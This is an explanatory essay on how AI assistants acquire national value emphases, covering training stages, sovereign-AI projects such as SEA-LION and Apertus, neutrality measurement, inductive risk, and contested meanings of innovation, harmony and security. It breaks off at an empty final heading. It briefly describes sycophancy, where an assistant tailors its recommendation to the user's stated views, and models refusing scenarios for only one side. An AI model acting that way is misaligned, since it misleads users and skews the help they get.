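# National Values in AI Assistants: Innovation, Harmony and Security

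## How AI assistants acquire values and what makes one national

An AI assistant is a product that answers questions and does tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known; DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France make rivals. Each assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous collection of it. Developers add written instructions and filters to the model. People use assistants for advice as well as facts, and governments have taken an interest in that advice. Governments regulate assistants, buy them, and in some countries fund their own, often hoping the result will reflect the nation's values.

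It is not obvious what would count as success in giving an assistant national values, because several groups of people shape it, at different times and sometimes in different countries. "The nation" may also mean either the population or the government.

### From training text to answer

Suppose a city councillor asks an AI assistant whether to allow driverless taxis on the city's streets next year, and everyone agrees on how often the cars crash, how many taxi drivers the city has, and where the cars' cameras send their footage. To make a recommendation, the assistant still has to weigh a new industry against the drivers' livelihoods and the risk that a foreign company ends up with footage of every street. An assistant's *value emphasis* is the weight it gives to one such value when it conflicts with another and the facts are held fixed.

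A single answer is weak evidence of an emphasis. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how training changes the opinions in models' answers, distinguishes a stance (the position in one answer) from a value (the leaning that underlies many answers). A reply in favour of the taxis is a stance, but it would take several similar replies on other topics, such as delivery drones and gene editing, to suggest a leaning towards innovation. "Value" in this sense describes a pattern in a model's answers and does not imply that the model cares about anything.

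The leaning can enter at several points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes model development in stages. In *pretraining*, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns to predict text, and the result is called a *base model*. Given the councillor's question, a base model might continue with an answer, or with more questions, as in a council agenda. Values can enter through the mix of documents. A model trained on far more enthusiastic writing about driverless cars than worried writing will more readily produce enthusiastic writing. Most training data comes from Western sources. The *prompt language*, meaning the language in which the user writes, can also matter, because the same question in Malay and in English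 may draw on different parts of what the model learned.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant that answers users. Developers show it example answers, or reward the answers that human raters or written rules favour, so it takes on the values of whoever decides what a good answer is. Outsiders can usually only guess at those decisions, but Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe theirs in *Apertus*, a paper on the model of that name from a group of Swiss universities. They wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles and gathered about 73,000 prompts on contentious subjects. A second model then graded possible answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the Charter, and training pushed Apertus towards the answers with high grades. One clause of the Charter asks for "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". If a councillor consulted a model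 trained this way, it might well suggest starting with a small pilot.

A developer can also state values directly in the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. The prompt that the Swiss team recommends for Apertus summarises the Charter and adds "Emphasize consensus-building and federalist principles". Some companies also publish a much longer rulebook that guides both training and instructions. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI's fixed rules take priority over the instructions of the business or agency that builds a service on the model, which in turn take priority over the user's. Much of the rest of the Model Spec is default behaviour that builders and users can change. A transport ministry that builds a service on an OpenAI model could therefore ask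 for a more cautious tone, or even a particular point of view, within the fixed rules.

The *output filter* comes last. It is software outside the model that blocks or replaces an answer before the user sees it. Values enter through the list of things to block. If taxi drivers' protests were on the list, the model could write the councillor a full answer, but the councillor would see only an apology. A filter can remove an answer or replace it with a stock sentence, but it can't make an answer favour security slightly more.

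Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) are published. Anyone who downloads such a model gets the effects of its pretraining and post-training, but not the original company's filter or system prompt, and can train it further. Firms in different countries may therefore handle different stages of what the user sees as one product.

### Five ways of being national

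The phrase "a Chinese assistant" or "a Swiss assistant" is ambiguous because it can refer to the developer's home country, the law that governs the assistant, whoever pays for it, the language of its training text, or the public it serves. For a ChatGPT subscriber in Ohio, all five point to the United States, or mostly do, and there is no need to distinguish them.

One version of SEA-LION combines a Chinese base model with training and funding from Singapore. SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a family of models from AI Singapore, a national research programme. According to its public description, AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT* started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AI Singapore then trained it to imitate a much larger Qwen model, a technique called distillation, on material in English and seven Southeast Asian languages.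 Singapore's National Research Foundation funded AI Singapore's part.

So the developer is Singaporean or Chinese, depending on whether the last stage of training counts or the first. The funding also came from both countries. Tan (2025), a Singaporean minister, said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION and a sister model were part of a S$70 million programme, but Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining. AI Singapore is subject to Singaporean law, and a hospital in Jakarta that ran its own copy would be subject to Indonesian law. Alibaba was subject to Chinese law when it made the base model, and the parameters could in principle still reflect anything Chinese rules required of that model.

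TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the Qwen base of an earlier version had learned from 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 119 languages and dialects. The collaboration added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, about one part in 360. A little late training can change a model's answers a good deal, but the training text as a whole can't be called Southeast Asian. The model's public also extends well beyond Singapore. Tan spoke of a region of over 680 million people, about one in a hundred of them Singaporean.

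Not every SEA-LION model is built on a Chinese one. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes another version, from late 2025, built on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. The name, team and intended public stay the same, but the pretraining moves from China to the United States. AI Singapore also warns that it has not aligned its Qwen version for safety and leaves that work to whoever deploys it, so besides Alibaba and AI Singapore, a third party in a third country may also influence how the model answers the councillor.

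South Korea's government excluded adaptations of foreign models from its own national model project. According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the science ministry asked for a domestic model whose makers had done everything from design to pretraining. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud's team, although the team had passed the performance tests. Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen that converts images into numbers, and kept Alibaba's parameters in it. The Asia Business Daily reported that teams could use open-source work only if they reset the parameters and retrained them on their own data. SEA-LION would fail that test. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, thought the test was mistaken because what mattered to him was the right to modify and run a model independently, wherever it came from.

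Neither standard is a good guide to a model's values, because a team with full rights over a foreign model may leave its leanings unchanged, and a team that trains from scratch may still import much of what shapes its model's values. Apertus would presumably satisfy the Korean ministry, since its Swiss makers pretrained it themselves. Yet about 60% of its pretraining text is English, a Qwen model graded answers against the Swiss Charter, and many of those answers came from Qwen and from Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta.

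Officials usually call this ambition *sovereign AI*, meaning AI that a state controls in some respect. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides this control into data, computing power, models and norms, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree, ranging from full domestic control to managed reliance on foreign suppliers. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise argue for the term "partial sovereignty" because, they say, real systems are hybrids. A state can own the data centre, for example, without having any say in what the assistant recommends. The project behind *Thomson* (2026), a model that its makers present as sovereign, treats the model's written principles as the core of sovereignty. It rejected commercial companies' principles as proprietary and liable to change, and took its own from an open project that invites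 public contribution. It does not claim that the model always follows them.

### A country's people and its government

A developer that sets out to give an assistant a nation's values has to decide whose values to use. *Population values* are the values that a country's people report in surveys, including how those values vary among them. The *government line* means the positions a government wants stated, or the topics it wants left out, whatever its people think.

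OpenAI treats local norms and local laws differently in its plans for country versions of ChatGPT, which include a pilot for students in Estonia. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the company promises to reflect the norms and respect the laws. Adaptation may change an answer's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company says it will comply and tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Under OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), local adaptation may override the more binding rules only for legal compliance. A single product can adapt to both norms and laws. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported a version for the United Arab Emirates that would fit the dialect and culture of the people who live there, as well as the legal landscape,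 which the state sets.

The councillor's question shows how the government's position and the public's values can differ. Suppose the government has made driverless cars a national priority, but most people tell pollsters they worry about the drivers' jobs. An assistant that urges a quick launch matches the government's position but not the majority view, while one that puts the drivers first does the opposite. In a country where ministers and voters both want the cars, one answer can match both. An assistant from abroad might put concerns about the camera footage first and match neither. If the public is almost evenly split, an assistant that always gives the majority's answer fails to represent nearly half of it. A government may also want the assistant not to answer questions about the drivers' protests, a preference that has no equivalent in a survey of values.

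The Swiss team wanted its Charter to reflect the population's values, and tested whether it did. Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article, and an average of 97.3% of those with an opinion said yes. This is weaker evidence of distinctively *Swiss* values than it looks, because only Swiss residents took part and clear, accurate answers would probably be popular in any country. When respondents ranked the eleven articles by importance, verified facts and sound reasoning came far ahead, while collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss article, was among the less important.

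Loose discussions of "national values" tend to conflate a country's people with its government. *AI's Country-of-Origin Effect*, a public diplomacy post on the CPD Blog, compares the answers ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek gave when asked why America supports Ukraine against Russia. Mistral focused more on Europe and NATO, and DeepSeek described American support as a cheap way to weaken a rival. The post concludes that each assistant echoed its home country's foreign policy and might spread its values. But the test used one question and no survey of French or Chinese citizens, so it can't distinguish a government's position from its public's. Nor does it clearly show that DeepSeek followed Beijing, because DeepSeek's answer also cited Russian war crimes and "energy blackmail", which would be odd in the official line of a country the post itself calls Russia's ally.

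Some differences between assistants come from errors or omissions, which better models and fewer filters would reduce. But even if every assistant were accurate, assistants from different nations could still give the councillor different advice. Two of them could report the same crash figures, the same number of taxi drivers and the same account of where the footage goes, yet one could advise a launch in the spring and the other a two-year trial. OpenAI acknowledges that in its own products, intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules in mathematics, but in ethics, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make."

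## How an accurate assistant can still favour some values over others

When two assistants agree on the facts about driverless taxis but still advise the councillor differently, more facts might narrow the disagreement but not necessarily end it. Queloz (2025), a philosopher at the University of Bern, argues that truths have to be consistent with one another, so a model that has learned many of them has some guide to the rest, but that values don't form such a system. New industries and secure jobs are both worth having, for example, but a city may not be able to have as much of each as it would like. Queloz concludes that people can't rely on language models for practical decisions as much as for factual questions, and have to do more of the thinking themselves.

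### What counts as a value emphasis

A value emphasis is the weight an assistant gives one value relative to another, so it shows only when the two conflict. Almost any assistant will agree that innovation and security are both good if asked about each separately.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared how ten models prioritised ten basic values, taken from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in a questionnaire of general statements and in concrete dilemmas that forced a choice. The models' priorities differed between the two settings. All ten shifted in the same direction on tradition and on benevolence, but only five shifted in the most common direction on security. A questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to how much an assistant will give up for security in a real dispute.

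Emphasis is also relative, so saying that an assistant leans towards security means little without a point of comparison, such as another assistant or the public's survey answers.

Factual errors and censorship can produce the same advice as a value emphasis. Suppose an assistant tells the councillor to keep foreign robotaxi companies out. It may believe, wrongly, that their cars send footage abroad, in which case correcting the error should change the advice. Or someone may have arranged for the assistant to leave out the fact that the foreign cars crash less often. The usual sign of such censorship is that the fact stays missing even when the councillor asks for it directly. (Researchers have measured both omissions and fabrications in Chinese models.) An assistant with a strong security emphasis might not mention the crash figures in its first answer, but it would supply them on request.

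Propaganda is harder to distinguish from giving some values more weight, because it can consist entirely of true sentences, but its conclusion is fixed in advance. An assistant that merely gave security a high weight should change its recommendation if the foreign cars turned out to be safer than local ones by a large enough margin, perhaps ten times, while a propagandist would keep the recommendation and look for a new argument.

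Adapting an answer to local custom changes the units, the mayor's form of address or the name of the licensing law, but not the recommendation. Agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, changes the recommendation to suit the user. An assistant that urges a fast launch on a councillor who says she loves robotaxis, and a delay on one who used to drive a taxi, has no steady emphasis, except perhaps on pleasing people. To address the risk of confusion, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) has AI judges rate only the model's answer, not the user's stated opinion. The judges mark, for example, whether the answer ignores trade-offs or omits one side's facts.

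### Leanings in true sentences

OpenAI accepts that an answer can be biased "even when individual facts are correct". *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's tests of its own models on about 500 questions. One of the most common problems was that the models stressed one side where several views were legitimate.

Any answer short enough to read leaves out most of what is true. If the assistant mentions the engineering jobs that robotaxis would create but not the driving jobs they would end, the councillor won't notice the omission without already knowing about the drivers. Omissions are also hard to detect with software. *MABPD* (2026) describes a system that looks for bias in news articles. Its developers sorted 100 of the biased articles that the system had missed and found that 46 were cases of omission and another 32 involved a slanted choice of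 sources.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, looked for leanings in answers to questions that did not ask for an opinion. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the official languages of the United Nations, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person. American companies' models, prompted in English, described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese companies' models did when prompted in Chinese. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. The researchers checked that the descriptions generally matched Wikipedia's summaries, which rules out gross confusion but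 not smaller errors, so some of the difference could still be factual.

The order in which facts are presented can change the impression they leave. "The cars crash less often than human drivers, but 4,000 people would lose their jobs" leaves the reader thinking about jobs, while reversing the two halves leaves the reader thinking about safety. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar pair of sentences about a speech and lists 38 techniques of this general kind, including attaching caveats to only one side. Each is easy to defend on its own, so the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many answers. Models also shift emphasis with no obvious purpose. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original in about 22% of cases and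 gave too much weight to its opening in about 6%.

A model's choice of words is easier to study if the researchers supply the facts. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 imaginary scenarios in which one country commits a war crime or a similar violation against another. They gave each scenario to seven open-weight models twice, with only the two countries swapped. A model that called the act a "security operation" in one version and an "invasion" in the other would be treating the countries unequally. An AI judge scored the inequality in each pair of answers from 0 to 15, based on loaded language, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and who got the blame.

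Any two long answers differ somewhat, so the researchers also ran the test with fictional countries and with pairs such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than these comparison countries. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, and it appeared mostly in loaded language and in how the models assigned blame. Although favouring a country is not the same as favouring a value, the prompt fixes the facts, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to ignorance.

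Some of the models refused the task, or disputed the scenario, for only one of the two countries, and this accounted for much of their gap. Such a refusal states nothing false, but it favours the side that still gets help. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model asked to write passages for and against various claims. The model refused to support potentially harmful claims but readily wrote against them. There may be good reasons for that policy, since one of the claims was that 5G causes COVID-19, but it puts preventing harm above hearing both sides.

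The same study found that Meta's Llama 3.1, working without outside documents, answered "Not Enough Evidence" to nearly half of the claims. Earlier research had found that ChatGPT 3.5 withheld a verdict on only 1 to 8 percent. The comparison is rough, because the claims may have been easier in one study, and both models are now old. But it raises the possibility that assistants with similar knowledge differ in how much evidence they need before giving a verdict.

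### When the evidence is good enough

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how much evidence to demand is partly an ethical question. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. This reasoning is called the *argument from inductive risk*. Inductive risk is the chance of error in any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

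For example, the councillor asks whether driverless taxis are safer than human drivers. Let *p* be the probability that the taxis are safer, *a* the harm from saying yes when they aren't, and *b* the harm from failing to say yes when they are. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*a* from saying yes and *pb* from holding back, so saying yes is better when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose the evidence puts *p* at 0.85. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the assistant should say that the cars are safer. If false reassurance is nine times as bad as needless caution, the threshold is 0.9, and the assistant should say that the same evidence does not yet show this.

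Douglas points out in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that institutions already set such thresholds in opposite directions. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing heart attacks, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

One objection is that the assistant could report the 85% and leave the rest to the councillor. Rudner anticipated this and replied that reporting a probability of 85% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 85%, which also requires deciding when the evidence is good enough. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* defends the objection, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It also defends Isaac Levi's objection that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act, and that only the second requires value judgements.

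The objection has some force for an assistant, because an error of two or three points in a reported probability will seldom change what a city does. An assistant that gives the number therefore leaves most of the judgement to the user. Levi's distinction helps less, because the councillor wants advice on how to act. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's original argument has weaknesses but concludes that people who advise policymakers can't avoid value judgements in practice. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) objects that scientists are badly placed to make decisions for society. One could say the same of AI companies, which is a reason to let somebody else choose the threshold, but a threshold is still needed.

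Values can also affect an answer before there is any probability to report. Douglas describes a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, which researchers completed in 1978. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about how much cancer there was. Whoever read the slides had to decide how to classify the doubtful ones. Too few cancer diagnoses would make dioxin look safer than it was and lead to weak rules, while too many would lead to needless rules. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s found less cancer, and its results were used to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. The councillor's crash figures probably depend on similar decisions, such as whether scraping a kerb counts as a crash.

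### Three robotaxi policies

Suppose the city has three options. *Open licensing* would admit any company that meets the ordinary safety rules. A *phased rollout* would add cars on a timetable agreed with the taxi drivers. Under *vetted suppliers only*, the city would admit only companies whose cameras and data storage it had inspected. The scores in the table are invented and are out of ten. The assistant multiplies each score by the weight of that value and adds the results to get a total. The weights sum to 1, and in each of the last three columns one value has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each.

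| Policy | Innovation | Harmony | Security | Total, innovation at 0.6 | Total, harmony at 0.6 | Total, security at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open licensing | 9 | 4 | 4 | **7.0** | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Phased rollout | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6.4 | **7.6** | 6.0 |
| Vetted suppliers only | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5.2 | 5.6 | **7.2** |

Each set of weights puts a different policy first, although the scores stay the same. An assistant could set out the whole table correctly and still recommend any of the three policies.

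If innovation has weight *w* and harmony and security split the rest equally, open licensing scores 4 + 5*w* and the phased rollout scores 7 − *w*, so open licensing wins only if *w* is above 0.5. Vetting beats the phased rollout only if the weight on security is above 3/7, or about 0.43. The phased rollout wins whenever the weight on harmony is above 0.2, including when all three values count equally.

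A tester can therefore infer little about an assistant's weights from the recommendation alone. An assistant that advises a phased rollout may give harmony a high weight or may have no particular emphasis. Assistants with innovation weights of 0.2 and 0.45 would give the same advice, while assistants with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 would give different advice. To work out the weights, a tester would need many cases with different scores.

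The example makes facts and values look easier to separate than they are, because the scores already depend on value judgements. A harmony score of 9 could mean that the drivers' union is content, or that passengers and non-union drivers are too. Innovation could mean more robotaxi companies next year or more engineering jobs in ten years. Such choices can decide the result. If the phased rollout got 7 for innovation instead of 6, open licensing would need an innovation weight above 0.6 to win, and the first column of totals would end in a tie. Adding up the scores is also contestable, because it assumes that enough innovation can make up for any loss of security. An official who thinks that footage of army barracks must never leave the country would reject that trade, however large the gain in innovation.

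Value emphasis is still a meaningful idea, even though the objection is right about the scores. Douglas thinks that evidence and values mix in practice, but still holds that they are different things. A test should hold fixed the facts that people with different values can agree on, such as the number of drivers or the location of the data centre. If two assistants get the same written facts and one consistently favours innovation more, they differ in emphasis, whether the difference arose in the scoring or in the weighting. Some of the difference might still come from factual beliefs that the prompt left open, such as how likely a hack is, so a careful test would state those too.

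### Could an assistant be neutral?

Emphasis can enter in so many ways that it may seem no assistant could be free of it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no AI system can fully achieve it. Whether assistants can be neutral is a practical matter for governments. A US executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI out of federal use, though it was unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

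The argument starts from the premise that nobody can deal with a political topic without taking some position. Even someone who aims to be neutral favours tolerance and civility over their opposites. This is true, but most people who disagree about robotaxis would accept this.

They add that there is no neutral point between the sides, because a moderate view is also a political view. The robotaxi table supports this. Equal weights lead to the phased rollout, which the taxi drivers would like much better than the robotaxi companies would, even though the weights look impartial.

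They argue that saying nothing does not help either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. If the assistant declines to advise and the councillor therefore does nothing, the existing taxi rules stay in force.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, since the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. This premise supports their case less than the others do, because an assistant might be neutral even if nobody could show it. Their last premise, a technical one, is that the people who select the training data and rate the answers pass their biases on to the model. Because a model's output is partly random, a particular answer could also lean one way even if the model were balanced on average. These are serious obstacles for current methods, but they do not show that neutrality is impossible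 in principle.

How far the argument succeeds depends on what neutrality means. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible because institutions always influence the society around them. An assistant with millions of users surely influences society too. Neutrality of aim is more attainable, since a company can at least try not to favour anyone. But the answer the councillor gets still affects her, whatever the company intended.

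Some thinkers reject ideological neutrality as a goal. Buyl and colleagues cite Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci for the view that the idea is ill-posed, and Chantal Mouffe for the alternative of letting rival viewpoints compete openly. They decline to say which of the 19 models they studied is the most neutral.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and describe eight ways to approximate it. An assistant could refuse to answer the councillor, or avoid the question by telling her how many taxis the city has. It could lay out all the reasonable views, or give its own and label the leaning. Developers could make a system that treats all users alike, one that matches each user's outlook, or one whose leanings they disclose. A country could also have many assistants with different leanings. Every method has a drawback.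 For example, refusing is safe and clear but not useful, while setting out every view is fair but can overload the reader and make weak positions look as credible as strong ones.

For the councillor, laying out the views would work fairly well. The assistant could tell her which policy is best under different weightings of the values and let her choose the weights. It would still have chosen to list innovation, harmony and security and to leave out, say, access for disabled passengers. But she could ask about that, and she would know much more about how the advice depended on her priorities than if she had been given a single recommendation.

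Developers have begun to measure approximate neutrality, but the results depend heavily on the test. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude assistant, gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, mainly on American issues, and checked whether both sides got equally good help (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Phan and colleagues used a stricter test, which looks for differences in rhetoric between answers on matched topics such as socialism and capitalism. No commercial model in their main comparison reached 50%, although these models were newer than the ones Anthropic tested.

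Even a single measure requires weighting. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that two AI graders weighted parts of the same instructions differently, with Claude putting more emphasis on whether the two answers had comparable substance and presentation. Inductive risk arises again when someone has to decide whether a score is good enough. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's argument to machine-learning research on predicting how people's lives turn out, where overestimating the algorithms could waste public money and underestimating them could deprive people of better policies. A government may likewise consider it worse to wrongly certify an assistant as neutral than to wrongly reject it, or the reverse.

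Still, partial neutrality seems achievable. Phan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to treat matched topics alike, using only about 500 prompts for balanced rhetoric and 500 for equal helpfulness. Its score for balanced rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The helpfulness score matters because a model can look balanced by being equally evasive with everyone. The researchers graded the final results with a different AI judge from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to score well with one judge.

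Their method also shows how the political middle depends on the country. For each topic in the rhetoric training, they generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer and gave the highest reward to responses halfway between them. The topics and labels came largely from American politics. A developer using the same method in France or South Korea would have to choose different answers for the two ends, and Americans might well consider the halfway point left or right.

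## Innovation, harmony and security as competing values

The scores in the robotaxi table depended on what innovation, harmony and security mean, and some of their possible meanings are nearly opposite. Two developers could both try to build a "harmonious" assistant and end up with products that give opposing advice. A popular scheme also uses these words, linking America with innovation, China with harmony and some third country with security. That scheme is hard to assess without first separating the meanings of each word.

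### Two kinds of innovation

Innovation can mean the freedom to try something without asking permission first. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from R Street, a think tank that favors this approach, calls it "permissionless innovation" and credits it with making American digital technology dominant. On this view, the councillor should let the robotaxi companies start and deal with problems as they come up.

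Innovation can also mean technical progress that a state chooses and organises. The city might then pick one promising local company, give it money and a test track, and keep its rivals off the roads until the chosen company was ready. A mayor could call either policy pro-innovation, although under the second, companies need the city's permission to operate.

Governments mix market-led and state-directed innovation. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database, promises conditions in which "private-sector-led innovation can flourish" and a "try-first" culture in industry. But it also provides for a national research strategy, a Pentagon programme on how AI models work, and federal investment in robotics and drones. China's government directs more openly. In 2017 it published a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030,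 according to Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*. Yet China's newest five-year plan, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, gives the market "the decisive role in resource allocation" and devotes a chapter to strengthening companies' position in research. The two countries therefore differ in the proportions, and valuing "innovation" doesn't determine which proportion an assistant should favour.

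### Harmony with and without disagreement

The classic Chinese statement about harmony, from the collected sayings of Confucius in the *Analects*, is a warning against too much agreement. It says that the good person "harmonizes but does not seek sameness", while the petty person does the reverse. The translation is by the philosopher Chenyang Li, whose paper *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (2008) traces the idea to comparisons with soup and music. A cook needs vinegar, salt and plum as well as fish, and each ingredient makes up for what the others lack.

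The soup comes from a story about a duke who boasted of how well he got on with his minister Ju. The philosopher Yanzi told him that Ju merely said yes when the duke said yes and no when the duke said no, which was like seasoning water with water. Li (2020), in *Active Harmony, Passive Harmony, Freedom, and Domination*, treats this as a case of domination that looks like harmony. The duke never threatened Ju and didn't need to, since both men knew who had the power. (A sycophantic assistant is a lot like Ju.)

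Li distinguishes two real forms of harmony, active and passive, from domination. In active harmony, people with different views engage with one another, adjust, and each get their due, and tension is a normal part of this. In passive harmony, they leave one another alone, like the neighbouring states in the Daoist classic *Daodejing* whose people can hear each other's roosters but never visit. Either form can exist within a hierarchy. A minister can serve a ruler in harmony as long as he can object when the ruler goes wrong and the ruler treats him with respect.

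Voluntary and enforced agreement can look identical from the outside, because in both cases nobody is arguing. The difference shows in what happens to a person who objects. The taxi drivers have reached an agreement if they accept a phased rollout after winning changes to the timetable, and could have held out for more, but not if they accept it because the last driver who complained lost his licence.

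Li's account is a reconstruction from several texts. *Harmony as an Ethical and Political Idea* describes another strand of the tradition, in which social and political thinkers often pictured the ideal community as static and something to preserve. An official who uses "harmony" to mean that everyone should keep their place therefore has some support in the Confucian tradition, though he is ignoring the *Analects* passage.

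The Chinese Communist Party's "harmonious society" contains both strands. In 2005 Hu Jintao, then China's president, described a society with democracy, the rule of law and "vitality", in which everyone shared in the wealth that reform had created. China Daily's *Building harmonious society important task for CPC* (2013) records that he expected this to bring "lasting stability and unity". The Party's Central Committee turned the idea into a long programme in October 2006. The Chinese text, in CECC's *Resolution on Major Issues Regarding the Building of a Harmonious Socialist Society* (2006), acknowledges that no society is without contradictions and calls for respect for difference, wider channels for complaints and collective bargaining over labour contracts. Li could endorse most of that. But the Party also instructs the media to keep to the correct line and promote its positions, and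 it declares itself the key to a harmonious society. The resolution lets people bring grievances to the authorities but not dispute who holds authority.

Li reports that Chinese people now use "having been harmonized" to mean being a victim of government interference. The joke works only because people still know the word's older meaning.

Singapore uses "harmony" to describe relations between communities. Its population has an ethnic Chinese majority and large Malay and Indian minorities, and the government's official Shared Values of 1991 include "racial and religious harmony" and "consensus, not conflict". The state backs these values with a 1990 law that lets a minister issue a restraining order against someone who stirs up ill will between religious groups. Singapore's version looks most like Li's passive harmony, and it differs from sameness because nobody has to become more like their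 neighbours. But Li holds that outsiders can't impose passive harmony on people who don't want it, so whether Singapore's harmony counts as reached or enforced depends on how far the communities themselves support the law. The answer may differ for a believer who feels protected and a satirist who has received an order.

### Whose security?

Security can mean the security of individuals, of the state or of the people who run the state. Protecting one often protects the others, as when police stop a bombing. But a government can also threaten the security of its own people, as in a story Li tells about Confucius. He met a woman living at the foot of Mount Tai, where tigers had killed her father-in-law, husband and son. When he asked why she didn't move away, she answered that there was no brutal government there.

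The 2006 resolution covers three kinds of security without separating them. The Central Committee calls for safer workplaces and less crime, which protect individuals. It also calls for a crackdown on hostile forces at home and abroad, which is meant to protect the state, and expects the army to help the Party consolidate its position in power. A newspaper report on a corrupt safety inspector would threaten the Party's security but improve that of individuals. An assistant told to "prioritise security" would have to guess which kind was meant.

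The word "security" also changes how people argue. Scholars of the Copenhagen School of international relations, including Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, developed the idea of *securitisation*, in which someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival. If the audience accepts this, measures that would normally need debate, evidence and compromise become acceptable at once. For example, if the city's lawyers describe the robotaxis' cameras as a privacy problem, the council will probably discuss storage rules and fines. But if the interior minister, with no new facts, describes the same cameras as a foreign spying network, the council may ban the cars that evening, and anyone who asks for the crash figures will seem not to understand the situation.

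American policy on AI seems to have moved in this direction. Yang compares a 2016 White House report with a 2019 executive order. The phrase "national security" appears five times in the report's 58 pages, mostly in agency names or lists. The order makes it a main reason for American leadership in AI from the start, and the economic aim shifts from growth to "economic security". Yang leaves open whether the new administration or competition with China caused the change. Some of the difference could also come from the type of document, since the report surveys a field and the order comes from a president, who has reason to sound urgent. On the Copenhagen account, using security language is only an attempt at securitisation, which succeeds if people accept exceptional measures as a result.

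In the epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls global technological dominance a "national security imperative", to be achieved through American innovation. The appeal to security here supports removing restrictions, not adding them as people usually expect. Security and innovation therefore favour the same policy, and anyone who objects to the deregulation can seem to oppose defending the country.

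### A whistleblower and a cartoon

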